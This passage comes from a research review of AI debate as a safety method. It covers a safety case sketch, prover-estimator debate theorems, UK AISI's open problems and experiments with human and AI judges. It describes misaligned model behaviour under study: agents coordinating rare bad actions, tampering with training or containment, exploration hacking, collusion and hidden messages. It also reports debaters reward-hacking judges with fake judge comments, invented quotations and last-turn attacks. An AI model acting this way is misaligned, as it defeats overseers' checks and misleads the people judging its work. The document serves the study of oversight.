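| Bad actions add up over three runs | About 52% over the three runs |
| The agent saves its bad actions for every third run | Certain in every third run |

In a high-stakes setting, a single bad action is enough to cause disaster. To bring the chance of disaster in one run below 1%, the error rate would have to fall from one in a thousand to about one in a million.

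Resetting the data centre is meant to prevent bad actions from adding up. But the agent might interfere with the reset, and copies of the same model might arrive at the same plan without communicating. The agent might also spread sabotage over many papers by making statements that are misleading but technically true. With continued training, it may become capable enough to do the same damage with fewer actions.

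An agent that saves up its bad actions is harder to rule out, because its average error rate is still exactly 0.1%. UK AISI's agenda explained that learning theory usually treats the remaining errors as random, but a sufficiently advanced model might choose when to make them. UK AISI's *How we’re addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* lists this problem separately from scalable oversight and assigns it to interpretability. Debate training is supposed to limit the average error rate, but that limit does not establish safety unless something else prevents the model from coordinating its errors.

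In a reply to readers, a co-author called this claim the weakest part of the sketch. The co-author thought the sketch should have given more weight to the possibility that the company would not maintain the set-up, for instance because the AI had persuaded someone to relax it or had tampered with its own continued training. The co-author described the claim as a stop-gap because the team eventually aimed to deal with high-stakes settings.

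The third and fourth claims both fail in those settings, and Buhl and colleagues accepted that the most dangerous superhuman systems would probably not be low-stakes. They hoped to extend the argument in two ways, though they were "far from confident" in either. A system could generate many candidate actions and use debate to screen them before acting on any. Methods for ruling out exploration hacking might also reveal the situations in which a model would behave differently, so that developers could include those situations in training. In the meantime, they thought, a carefully contained early system could be low-stakes and still do alignment research that helps make later systems safe.

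### Dividing up the missing work

Buhl and colleagues sorted the gaps into five groups:

1. Debate rules need to defeat obfuscated arguments, catch shifting definitions, limit the effect of human bias and do without stability. They also have to be simple enough for training to find the equilibrium.
2. Experiments need to show whether debate works in practice, and whether obfuscated arguments and instability actually arise. Most earlier experiments had used a single set of reading-comprehension questions and debates that split claims very little.
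3. Researchers know little about how serious exploration hacking is or how to prevent it.
4. High-stakes settings require protection against coordinated errors and against models that only pretend to be aligned.
5. Someone has to work out how far honest answers lead to aligned actions. An AI researcher could be honest and still be wrong.

They concluded that the argument "is not strong with current techniques". In the forum version, they added that they were not confident anyone could fill the gaps.

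The agenda used these gaps to organize research, an approach Pfau had described in an April talk, *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* (2025). The team planned to break promising alignment proposals into safety case sketches, identify the missing pieces, and find and fund specialists to work on them. Many of the specialists would come from fields such as complexity theory, game theory and cognitive science, and would not need to understand the whole argument. For example, one group could look for a way to find the situations in which a model would behave badly, while another designed debate rules assuming that the first group would succeed. The team thought such problems could occupy ten times as many theorists as were then working on alignment.

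One reader did not expect debate to succeed but welcomed the agenda because many of its subproblems would matter under other approaches too. This overlap is an advantage, but it also means that some of the hardest subproblems, such as exploration hacking and coordinated errors, are general alignment problems that debate does not make any easier. A member of the team replied that writing the sketch had made exploration hacking seem a larger part of the problem than before, and found this encouraging because exploration hacking might be solvable.

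The agenda also returned to the problem that success on tasks people can easily check may hide failures elsewhere. One remedy is to test the theory's assumptions instead of its final result. To test stability, for instance, researchers can make small changes to a debate's inputs and see whether the answer changes, without knowing the right answer. Another remedy is to have one team secretly give a model bad goals, then apply the alignment method and measure how much of the bad behaviour survives.

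### Objections from safety engineering

Engineers in industries such as nuclear power and aviation have used safety cases for decades, and some doubt that AI researchers have borrowed the method properly. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue that safety cases for advanced AI concentrate on the decision to deploy a finished system, whereas in other industries a safety case begins with development and continues until the system is retired. An aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and test flights without a crash are only part of the evidence. They also find faults in how some of the AI sketches connect claims to evidence, and warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what its authors already believed.

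They list the debate sketch among the work they criticize but do not examine its argument, and only some of their objections apply to it. The sketch does not rest on tests of a finished product, because its first two claims are about how developers train the system and its third covers the whole period of use. Its empty evidence boxes also do not look like an attempt to reassure anyone. But the sketch starts with a model that has already been through its initial training, and does not consider whether other choices at that stage would have made the model less dangerous.

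The criticism is most useful for the fourth claim, which depends on a company resetting the data centre, keeping it sealed and continuing the training exactly as planned. Buhl and colleagues suggest a commitment to regular outside verification. A safety engineer would also expect a record of each hazard and the company's response, and a named person responsible for deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

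## June 2025 onward: prover-estimator debate and the lists of open problems

The safety case of May 2025 relied on debate rules that nobody had yet published. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) published them the following month in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a summary of a paper they had written with Georgios Piliouras. The paper proves that under the new rules, a dishonest debater can expect to gain almost nothing from an obfuscated argument. The result depends on stability, an open assumption that limits which questions an honest debater can be sure of winning.

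### The rules

In earlier versions of recursive debate, Bob chose which of Alice's subclaims to dispute, so he lost if he could not find the flaw. Now he only has to say how likely each subclaim is to be true, and Alice chooses where the debate goes next. Alice is the "prover" and Bob the "estimator":

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob states the probability that the answer is yes. Alice receives a small reward, which is larger on average the more Bob's estimate favours her answer.
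2. Alice says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right, and splits her claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for each subclaim. It may depend on whether the earlier subclaims are true.
4. The judge checks whether Bob's new estimates fit his earlier one. If they imply a different probability for the whole claim, Alice gains in proportion to the difference if she predicted its direction, and loses by the same amount if she predicted the opposite.
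5. Alice picks one subclaim, and the debaters repeat steps 2 to 4 for it.
6. In the last round, the judge decides directly whether the remaining claim is true. Alice gains or loses according to whether Bob's estimate was wrong in the direction she predicted.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains. The stakes grow at least fourfold from one round to the next.

### A bug that nobody can find

Brown-Cohen and Irving compare an obfuscated argument to a program written as one giant function, which is probably full of bugs, though neither the programmer nor the reviewer knows where they are. In a smaller example, suppose Alice claims that a program is correct, divides it into four sections, and claims that each section is correct. Alice and her opponent both know from a failed test that exactly one section has a bug, but neither can tell which.

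Bob puts the chance that the program is correct at 0 and gives each of its four sections a 75% chance of being correct. If the sections were independent, these estimates would conflict, because all four would be correct about 32% of the time. Bob avoids the conflict by making each estimate depend on the earlier sections. He gives the first section a 3/4 chance. If the first is correct, he gives the second 2/3, and if the first two are correct, he gives the third 1/2. If the first three are correct, the bug must be in the fourth, so he gives it 0. The chance that all four are correct is then 3/4 × 2/3 × 1/2 × 0 = 0, which matches his estimate for the whole program.

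Alice now has to pick a section and predict which way Bob's 75% is wrong. The judge then inspects that section.

| Alice's prediction | Section is correct (3 in 4) | Section has the bug (1 in 4) | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% is too low | +0.25 | −0.75 | 0 |
| 75% is too high | −0.25 | +0.75 | 0 |

She gains nothing on average, even though Bob never found the bug. Under the older rules, he would have had to guess the right section and would have failed three times out of four.

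If the program is correct and Alice knows it, Bob does best to agree with her from the start, which leaves her with the small reward from step 1. If he gives 0% for the program but nearly 100% for every section, the judge will see at once that his estimates conflict. He can avoid this by also lying about the sections, but then he has to lie about the parts of a section, and so on until the judge checks one of them. Because the stakes grow each round, he can then lose more than he has won. Stakes of 1, 4 and 16 add up to 21, while the fourth round has a stake of 64.

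One reader asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. In the example, she would pick the faulty section, say 75% is too high, and gain 0.75 every time, even though this exposes the flaw in her own argument. Irving replied that both debaters are supposed to have the same rules of thumb, as two copies of one model would, and that Bob should be able to see either Alice's reasoning or the information she works from. If Alice were a stronger or very different model, the result would not hold. Irving said the researchers had been thinking in these terms for years but had failed to say so explicitly.

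### What the theorem promises

The main theorem has two parts. First, if a question has a suitable argument, an honest Alice can guarantee herself a known minimum reward, whatever Bob's strategy or computing power. Second, for any strategy Alice uses, Bob has one that limits her average reward to about that minimum multiplied by the share of questions she answers correctly. If the minimum is 1 and Alice is right 70% of the time, Bob can hold her to about 0.7, so she would do better to answer every question correctly.

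At equilibrium, the probability that Alice is right is more than 1 − 4ε, where ε is the size of the errors in Bob's estimates that her arguments must withstand. If ε is 1%, she is right more than 96% of the time. In this kind of equilibrium, Alice commits to a strategy first and Bob gives his best response. To approximate this in training, the paper recommends updating Bob several times for every update to Alice.

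The proof constructs Bob's strategy through repeated corrections. He starts by treating every combination of true and false subclaims as equally likely. Whenever Alice can predict his errors better than chance, he adjusts his estimates to remove that advantage. For a fixed number of subclaims, reducing her advantage to 1% takes on the order of 10,000 adjustments. Bob's final estimates may still be far from the truth on individual questions, but Alice can't distinguish them from the truth.

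The rules also make training more efficient. Suppose a question of size 1,000 has a full argument of a billion (1,000³) steps, with one flaw. In the doubly-efficient debate of 2023, both debaters would have to work through the whole argument. In the older recursive debate, a Bob who chose branches at random would find the flaw about once in a billion debates, far too rarely to learn from. Under the new rules, about a thousand debates are enough to give a useful training signal, ignoring constant factors.

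These guarantees have several conditions:

- Alice's honest argument must be stable.
- Alice must know the correct answer to every subclaim in it. The paper calls such an argument "provable" for her.
- Bob needs more computing power than Alice. For *q* subclaims per round, one factor in the extra cost is 2^(2*q*), which is 256 for four subclaims and about a million for ten.
- Human judgement must be right about the claims at the bottom of the argument.
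- Training has to find Bob's strategy. The paper's own construction cannot be run in practice, because each adjustment requires the true answers. It proves that a good strategy of limited size exists, but not that training will reach it.

The last condition leaves open much of the older question about training, which Lechner and colleagues later raised about debate theory in general.

### Stable and unstable arguments

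An argument is stable if small errors in the probabilities of its subclaims cause only small errors in the conclusion. More exactly, suppose that each of Bob's estimates is within ε of the true probability, whatever the earlier subclaims turned out to be. The argument is stable if

|P[claim holds, using Bob's estimates] − P[claim holds, using the true probabilities]| < *ρ*ε.

The theorem sets *ρ* to 1/2, so the error in the conclusion must be less than half the largest error allowed in the subclaims. In the following examples, every subclaim is true and Bob understates each one slightly.

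| What the claim needs | Bob's estimate for each subclaim | What this implies for the claim | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any two of three independent studies hold up | 90% | 97.2% | Yes |
| All three steps of a proof are correct | 90% | 72.9% | No |
| All 100 steps of a proof are correct | 99% | 36.6% | No |

The last row shows why honest debaters need stability. Bob can say that a correct proof is probably wrong while giving each step a 99% chance of being correct, without contradicting himself. Alice can dispute any step, but she gains very little because Bob's estimate is only one percentage point off.

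A reader suggested another unstable question, whether the largest person in the world is a man. Suppose a random man and a random woman were about equally likely to be the larger of the two. A slight change in those odds would barely matter for any one pair, but among billions of people it could determine whether the largest is a man.

The paper argues that requiring stability is reasonable for loosely defined questions, since an argument that collapses after a tiny change is not very reliable. Scientists who combine the results of many studies often check whether leaving out any one study changes the conclusion. Instability is a good reason to distrust a review of the evidence on caffeine, but a weaker reason to reject a mathematical proof, which depends on every step and may still be certain.

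Real arguments usually mix the two kinds of step. In *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of research problems from August 2025, UK AISI expects most practical computations to have at least one unstable point. For example, a debater may have to interpret a question before collecting evidence, and a wrong interpretation ruins everything that follows. The theorems treat such steps as known to everyone, which UK AISI calls unrealistic for debates in ordinary language. It suggests weaker stability might be enough if the rules only had to prevent deliberate mistakes, because accidental ones probably do less harm.

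### Independent evidence

The paper offers one general way to make an argument stable, which is to replace each question to a person with several questions about independent pieces of evidence and take the majority answer. The mathematician John von Neumann used a similar idea to build reliable machines from unreliable parts. The paper proves that a stable version of an argument exists if every human judgement in the argument has enough independent evidence behind it.

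Somebody then has to know that the evidence is independent. If three studies each have a 90% chance of being right and their errors are unrelated, the majority is right about 97% of the time. But if all three rely on the same dataset, they may be wrong together, and the majority is no more reliable than one study. Asking people about each study separately can't reveal that they share a dataset.

The announcement describes stability as necessary for usefulness but not for safety. That is true of the theorem, but when developers create stability by majority vote, safety depends on the evidence really being independent. The paper acknowledges this and leaves open how a judge could establish independence. UK AISI later listed independence as a separate research problem, warning that an AI system could create high confidence in a false claim by supplying many pieces of evidence that only look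 independent.

Proponents still considered the problem unsolved. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, including Pfau and Irving, say that debate may not work for research tasks without clear criteria of success, because it has no good way of combining correlated evidence. The safety case had proposed debate for AI agents doing alignment research. Bowkis and colleagues argue that such agents could produce convincing but wrong safety assessments even if none of them were trying to sabotage the work.

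### Questions without a stable argument

If a question has no stable argument that Alice can defend, the honest strategy no longer guarantees her the minimum reward. Bob can still stop her from benefiting from lies, because the limit on dishonest play doesn't require her argument to be stable. The paper suggests that developers check Alice's average reward. If it reaches the known minimum, training has succeeded and her answers are mostly right. If it stays lower, they should not rely on her answers.

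This is a useful warning sign, but it applies to a whole collection of questions and does not identify which answers to reject. Buhl and colleagues had expected the new rules to produce no answer when a question was unstable. UK AISI was more cautious in August, writing that where no perfect answer exists, the theorems guarantee nothing and "the debate could output anything".

UK AISI therefore proposed looking for rules that guarantee honesty even when they can't guarantee correctness. A system might not know whether a proposed experiment will succeed, but it could still give its best guess. UK AISI tentatively suggested calling a system honest if no simple procedure that draws on the debaters' own abilities can distinguish its correct lines of reasoning from its incorrect ones much better than chance. Such a system would already have taken into account any usable information about its mistakes.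 Honesty in this sense is a weaker goal than the correctness assumed in the safety case, and UK AISI hoped it would need less stability and computing power.

### Barnes and Pfau on what had changed

Barnes, who had described obfuscated arguments in 2020, was impressed by the paper but did not think it should greatly change anyone's view of whether such arguments are a problem for recursive methods. Barnes also found the title's claim to avoid obfuscation a bit misleading. Jacob Pfau of UK AISI asked why, suggesting that Barnes might always have seen obfuscation as a threat only to completeness, or that Bob's strategy, which the paper proves exists, might be too inefficient to matter in practice.

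Debate rules are sound if they never lead the judge to accept a falsehood, and complete if they allow an honest debater to establish every truth. Rules that made the judge reject every claim would be sound but useless. In 2020 it was difficult to achieve both soundness and completeness, because honest and obfuscated arguments could look the same to the judge.

Barnes confirmed Pfau's first suggestion. The 2020 problem had been to distinguish a certain class of honest arguments from obfuscated ones, and Barnes had never denied that ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated could give soundness. Barnes thought that the new rules did not solve the original examples. One of these was an honest proof that a standard test can show that a number is not prime. That proof is unstable because every step matters, so the theorem does not guarantee that a debater who presents it will win.

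The two researchers disagreed less about the mathematics than about what the problem had been. The theorem is good reason for encouragement if the worry was that any liar could defeat any honest opponent by obfuscation, because it removes the liar's advantage without requiring the judge to reject every long argument. It offers much less to someone who mainly wanted to establish truths supported by long chains of reasoning. Brown-Cohen and Irving had acknowledged in the announcement that the paper did not resolve whether most questions have stable arguments in practice.

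Barnes saw two ways debate might still overcome obfuscation. The first is that obfuscation rarely arises in practice. The 2020 recipe for building obfuscated arguments might not work for every false claim, or debaters might usually have a short, stable argument for what they know. Barnes thought exceptions were easy to find, such as a model that has learned to translate a language without translated examples, but said they might be uncommon. The honest debaters in OpenAI's experiments may also have used the wrong tactics, and might have done better with several independent lines of evidence.

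The second is to find rules for recognizing when debaters could locate a flaw if there were one. Mathematicians can often locate flaws because their concepts let them quickly judge whether a proposed lemma is plausible. Such rules would let a judge trust some long and unstable arguments, but they still wouldn't reveal knowledge for which a model has no argument that people can understand.

Pfau was more interested in the resources debate would require. Pfau argued that language models already apply much of what they learn on checkable tasks to less clearly defined ones, so debate will matter in practice if developers can use it to make this more reliable without using too many resources. To find out how often stable arguments exist, Pfau proposed a debate about whether a textbook uses theorem *Y* to prove theorem *X*, with only the debaters able to see the proof. A dishonest debater could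 present a different, correct proof. The honest one would have to explain why the textbook's approach was more natural, and Pfau did not know what would count as independent evidence for that.

### Errors in unknown places

Another reader, Charlie Steiner, asked what would happen if people always found cheerful claims probable and gloomy ones improbable. Alice writes the subclaims, so she can word them to suit the bias. Steiner thought she would win whether Bob predicted the judge's mistaken answers and risked contradicting himself, or kept his estimates consistent and risked disagreeing with the judge.

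Irving agreed that this was a big issue and separated it from the question of whether training works. If people's shared biases make the full procedure *M* unsafe, a debate that reproduces its answers perfectly will be unsafe too. He was particularly concerned about using such methods for safety research, because people like to believe that a new safety scheme will work.

A month earlier, Irving's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* had described one possible defence. Like UK AISI's agenda, it assumes that people are wrong about an unknown small share of questions, ε. Bob may overrule the judge's answers on any set of questions no larger than that share. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only with an argument that survives every such set of changes.

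It is hard to decide which set of questions ε should be a fraction of. People may be wrong about only one in a thousand of the questions they normally meet, while a skilled debater asks almost only the questions they get wrong. A reader raised the related problem that all the questions relevant to one narrow topic may make up less than ε of all possible questions, so Bob could overrule every answer that matters and Alice could never win.

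There is also no straightforward way to measure ε when nobody knows the right answers. One suggestion was to compare ordinary judgements with those of larger, more expert teams who take more time. Another was to raise ε until the system stops making progress and then lower it a little. The second method sets the level of protection by how much still allows progress, and does not establish that this level is safe.

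### Proofs that allow for human judgement

A proof "relativises" if it still holds when everyone involved can consult the same oracle, such as the one that represents human judgement in doubly-efficient debate. Irving and Simon Marshall argued for such proofs in "The need to relativise in debate" (2025).

The best-known result that fails this test is one of the single-prover methods that doubly-efficient debate could not use. It lets the judge check the prover's answer to any problem in PSPACE by asking random questions, without a second debater. The method turns logical statements into arithmetic. "*x* and *y*" becomes *x* × *y*, where 1 means true and 0 means false, and the judge tests the result with other numbers, such as *x* = 3 and *y* = 5. This makes sense for a formula, but if *x* is a person's opinion on whether a contract clause is ambiguous, *x* = 3 has no clear meaning. In a debate,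 by contrast, Bob can point to a false step in Alice's reasoning whether the step is a calculation or a prediction of someone's opinion.

The same arithmetic would also make stability too easy. Irving pointed out that it can produce many apparently independent pieces of evidence for a single answer. Alice would not know how to answer the strange new questions it creates, so the theorem excludes them by requiring her to know the answer to each subclaim. That requirement also excludes some true arguments, including those with intermediate steps that nobody can yet verify.

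Theory has made clearer progress on the judge's workload. The logarithmic limit in "Debate is efficient with your time" (February 2026) establishes how much of the record a judge has to read when the debaters are perfect and the judge never errs. It doesn't establish how long a person needs to think about the disputed step, or how many people must answer when opinions differ. Unlike prover-estimator debate, it also doesn't protect a Bob who can't find the false step.

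### The Alignment Project's lists

In August 2025, UK AISI published research problems for the Alignment Project, an international fund of more than £15 million for work on AI alignment and control. The problems are arranged by academic field so that specialists can take them up. Sorted instead by what debate has to assume, they cover all five of the questions about its premises:

| Question | What remains unproven | Work that UK AISI asks for |
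|---|---|---|
| Is the judge good enough? | Debaters cannot exploit errors that people share | Rules that block biased questions, and trials with people |
| Is honesty the winning strategy? | It still wins when debaters can collude or know that they are in training | Models of debate with such players |
| Can training find it? | Debaters do not hold back good arguments | Tests on models deliberately trained to hold back |
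| Can a judge check the steps? | Important questions have stable arguments | Weaker conditions, and experiments with small changes |
| Does good behaviour last? | Correct answers leave no room for hidden aims | Ways to control choices between equally good answers |

The complexity theorists' list opens with the claim that every existing set of debate rules is inadequate in some way. Several of its problems concern features dropped from prover-estimator debate to defeat obfuscation. Bob no longer presents counterarguments, for example, and can't cross-examine earlier copies of Alice. UK AISI asks whether new rules could restore both. It also asks how accurately Alice must estimate probabilities, and whether Bob could manage with less computing power. UK AISI suspects that any general method for finding Bob's strategy will take exponential time, and wants either a proof of this or reasonable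 assumptions under which a faster method exists.

UK AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory* returns to a question on which the 2018 paper had offered only a hope. Economists usually assume that players have fixed goals, but training changes what a debater wants. A debater that knows this may play to avoid being changed, even if it loses the debate as a result. AI systems might also collude in ways that people can't, for instance by showing each other part of their code to make a promise believable. UK AISI asks which equilibrium concept suits such players, and how independent two models must be before one can safely check the other. The second question is difficult for prover-estimator debate because the method needs Bob to know whatever Alice knows. Copies of one model easily meet that requirement, but they may also cooperate more easily against the judge.

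Much of UK AISI's *Cognitive Science* returns to the questions Irving and Askell asked in 2019, such as whether several judges do better together and whether more time to think helps. It adds that recent debates between people had not used cross-examination, and that nobody had tried prover-estimator debate with human participants. It proposes trying the stability test from the May agenda on human judges.

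One problem that UK AISI's *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning* sets for machine-learning researchers is to implement a newer probabilistic version of debate with existing language models. Researchers did this for prover-estimator debate in 2026. Others are to find out whether exploration hacking happens in practice and whether ordinary techniques that encourage varied behaviour can prevent it. One proposed measure is to train a separate model to predict how much a debater could gain from further exploration. This would help only if the predictor detected opportunities the debater was deliberately leaving untried.

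UK AISI also describes a danger that remains even when every answer is correct. Many research tasks have several equally good solutions, and a misaligned model could consistently choose the ones that serve its aims. It might write a working program that is easy to attack later, or hide a message in its choice of words. One remedy is to make the model choose randomly among good solutions, for example by requiring its answer to hash to a particular value. But the model could reword its preferred solution until it passed, so the requirement would have to apply to the substance of the answer. Theoretical work in September 2026 likewise found that correct verdicts do not make the whole exchange between debaters and judge safe.

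## Experiments that tested the assumptions, 2022–2026

In its lists, UK AISI asked for experiments on premises that researchers had been partly testing since 2022. The early experiments mostly tested whether a debate helps a judge pick the right answer. In 2026, more researchers began to study what debaters learn when training rewards them for winning. Nearly all of this work used questions with known answers, so it is only indirect evidence about questions whose answers nobody can check.

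### Text the judge could not see

Most studies before 2025 used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages of text. Parrish and colleagues (2022) had people argue for competing answers to human judges, and found that one or two rounds of argument did not make the judges significantly more accurate. Debate did better when only the debaters could read the passage. In this set-up, Michael and colleagues (2023) found that debates between people helped human judges more than consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. They found no such benefit when GPT-4 played the debaters. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debates between AI models did help both human and AI judges more than consultancy, and that selecting more persuasive arguments made the judges more accurate. Arnesen and colleagues (2024) found that training AI debaters by self-play improved an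 AI judge's accuracy.

In 2024, a Google DeepMind team led by Zachary Kenton tested debate with AI debaters and AI judges on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics and coding. When the debaters had no text hidden from the judge, the results were weaker, and debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) suggest in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that some of the earlier gains from debate came from retrieving evidence and not from checking answers better. Suppose a judge must decide why a character left home, and a letter halfway through the story gives the reason. A judge who can't read the story can only guess without a debate. In a debate, the honest debater quotes the letter, while the liar can quote only less relevant lines. A judge with the story could have found the letter without a debate. In the 2018 experiment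 with handwritten digits, the judge likewise saw only the pixels that the debaters revealed.

Some of these studies also compared debate with a weak alternative, a single adviser. The experimenters often told the adviser which answer to defend, so it might argue for a false one unopposed, while every debate included someone arguing for the truth. Later studies made the comparison fairer by letting the adviser choose its own answer.

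### AI judges and the idea of a threshold

Elasky and colleagues tested debate without hiding any text from the judge. A stronger model proposed an answer, a second copy of it agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. In the comparison condition, the proposer defended its answer without the second copy responding. The tasks were competition programming, competition mathematics and ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles about patterns in coloured grids. Computers could check all the answers.

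In June 2026, Elasky and colleagues reported that debate helped in five of eight combinations of models and tasks. They also read a sample of transcripts from the programming and puzzle tasks to see how often judges that reached the right verdict had checked the answer for themselves.

| Debater and judge | Task | Change in judge's accuracy, in percentage points | Correct verdicts the judge had checked: consultancy, debate |
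|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +10.8 | 88%, 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +10.9 | 100%, 100% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +7.6 | 99%, 98% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Mathematics | +2.5 | Not reported |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Mathematics | +5.0 | Not reported |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.3 (not significant) | 82%, 31% |
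| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Mathematics | +1.5 (not significant) | Not reported |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | +0.6 (not significant) | 67%, 53% |

The weakest judges summarized the critic's argument instead of checking it. Elasky and colleagues concluded that debate helps only judges above a certain level of capability, much as Irving and Askell had guessed about people in 2019. But the smaller gpt-oss model gained from debate in mathematics and not in programming, so any threshold would have to vary between subjects. Even the gain in mathematics is doubtful, because on the researchers' main measure, which gives equal weight to right and wrong answers, the judge scored 0.746 after a debate and 0.750 after only reading the proposed answer. The judge scored higher after debate than after consultancy only because the proposer's defence of its own answer in consultancy had lowered the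 judge's score.

The May preprint by Elasky and colleagues gave a different explanation for the results on programming and puzzles. Debate helped when the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked what the critic said. The judge's raw capability did not predict where debate would help. The earlier explanation implies that developers need a stronger judge, while this one implies that they need a larger gap between critic and judge. Eight combinations are too few to decide between the two explanations.

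These critics also had little reason to mislead anyone, because nobody had trained them to win and they could agree with the proposer. One commenter said this sounded more like a grader with extra help than adversarial debate, and the researchers accepted that their game was not adversarial. They also suspected that judges often just adopted the critic's opinion. The study is therefore good evidence that a competent second opinion can help a weak judge, but it does not show whether an opponent who benefits from the judge's mistakes can also help.

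The judge did as well after reading only the critic's opening statement as after a full debate with rebuttals. The 2018 case for debate depended on long exchanges narrowing a dispute until the judge could settle it, but no evidence of this appeared in these tasks.

### Human judges

The best recent evidence about people is more encouraging, though the gains are modest. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked 507 people questions with known answers about unfamiliar developments in science and technology, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror images of ordinary biological molecules). They arranged for about half of these judges to start with a false belief about the general topic. In the main debate condition, each judge gave an answer, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and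 answered again.

Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% in the debate group and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% in the consultancy group. However, the debate group had started about ten points behind and finished about nine points ahead. Its final accuracy was not far above the 50% expected from guessing. OpenAI's team had wanted more than 90% from its debates between people, which had better-screened judges and more time.

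Small groups of judges did better than individual judges, which addressed one of the open questions of 2019. When the groups voted, with more weight given to confident members, their accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Discussion among the judges after the debate brought no further gain. Judges who were at least 85% sure after a debate were right 75% of the time, compared with about 61% for all judges. Developers could use only the confident verdicts as a training signal, but they would have to discard almost three-quarters of all verdicts.

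AI judges given the same debates did not improve reliably. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Some of the stronger models had less room to improve because they started with much higher accuracy than the people, but that doesn't explain Gemma's fall. In panels of identical AI judges, a judge in the minority gave up a correct answer more often than a wrong one (25.8% of cases against 17.7% in panels of three). The pattern reversed in panels of different models. Carro and colleagues think this may count against the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, although the judges held their false beliefs only because the researchers had told them to.

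People also remain open to manipulation, as Liu and colleagues found with rhetoric that exploits cognitive biases.

### Does training favour honest answers?

A judge who does well with ordinary debaters may do badly once training has taught the debaters to exploit that judge's errors. Learning to earn reward by exploiting scoring errors is called reward hacking. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested whether an opponent prevents it in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. The Google DeepMind team included Brown-Cohen and Rohin Shah, who had helped to develop or defend debate.

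Alice solves a competition mathematics problem, Bob criticizes her solution, and an AI judge decides whether her final answer is right. The judge votes eight times. If six votes favour Alice, she receives 0.75 and Bob receives 0.25. One model, similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash, plays both roles and learns from both. The judge is a weaker model that solves about two-thirds of such problems itself and does not change during training. The researchers used the right answers only to measure the results.

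When Alice trained against the judge with no opponent, her reward kept rising, but her accuracy rose and then fell. She learned to insert comments made to look as if they came from the judge or another participant. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained such comments. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial.

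With Bob present, Alice's accuracy reached a slightly higher peak and stayed there. On problems held back from training, her accuracy peaked at 72.6% without Bob, 74.7% with him, and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded her according to the known answers. Debate thus achieved about 45% of the improvement that came from using the known answers. Kenton and colleagues consider the lasting accuracy more important than the two-point gain, because developers whose tasks can't be checked would not know when to stop training.

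The experiment also bears on the 2018 worry that training would cycle instead of settling. The researchers played Alice and Bob against slightly earlier and later versions of each other. Both improved at first and then levelled off, with no clear sign of cycling. This is the best evidence so far that self-play can reach a stable pair of strategies, but those strategies need not be honest.

In early runs, Bob exploited the judge's preference for length by writing longer and longer critiques, and he won almost every debate. The researchers had to limit him to between 50 and 150 words. They think debaters will probably hack the judge unless the rules restrain them. The word limit is crude, since Bob may need more than 150 words to explain a subtle mistake.

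Some of Bob's instructions were to confirm correct solutions and raise only serious flaws. He often conceded early in training but rarely did later, because attacking brought him more reward. In a separate test, the researchers told Alice to give wrong answers, but training overrode that instruction too, and she learned to solve the problems correctly. The reward therefore made Alice more truthful and Bob less so. Unlike the debaters of 2018, Bob could not choose his side, and agreeing with a correct solution reduced his reward.

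In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, an announcement with the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept this outcome, writing that Bob "may lie" and that the method would still be working correctly. The two want Bob to attack Alice's first answer as hard as he can, like a lawyer who argues a case whatever the truth, because developers would keep only that answer once the system is in use. In 2018, proponents had hoped that both debaters would try to tell the truth in every equilibrium. The newer premise is weaker, but it still requires that the judge reward correct answers more than wrong ones despite Bob's lies.

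### Can a debater who knows the truth convince the judge?

The most direct test of debate's central claim is a smaller experiment in the same paper. Kenton and colleagues fixed Alice's solutions and trained Bob with the known answers. Bob learned to classify solutions as right or wrong accurately when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. He could recognize a wrong solution but had trouble convincing the judge that it was wrong. The researchers suspect that the judge was too hard to persuade or its verdicts too noisy.

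This resembles the honest debater's position in an obfuscated argument. The cause appears to be different, because nothing suggests that Bob could not find the flaws. It is still a problem for the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, since a refutation has to persuade the judge.

The researchers also weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its verdict to fewer than fifty words. Bob then bluffed, often by inventing quotations from Alice's solution, and easily swayed the judge. Letting Alice reply made the verdicts more reliable. Her accuracy nearly matched that of the ordinary debate with the stronger judge, although she too resorted to capital letters and accusations. Elasky and colleagues, by contrast, found that rebuttals add nothing. A reply may matter more when training has given the critic a reason to lie.

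Wells and colleagues had described a similar mixture of progress and deception in July 2026. They trained a Qwen model to debate mathematics problems before a weaker AI judge. The proposer became more accurate, and with the weaker of two judges it did better than a model trained without a critic. But the critic learned to condemn solutions in harsh, emotive language, and the judge increasingly rejected correct ones. In longer debates, the critic first called the solution correct and then attacked it in the last turn, when the proposer could no longer answer.

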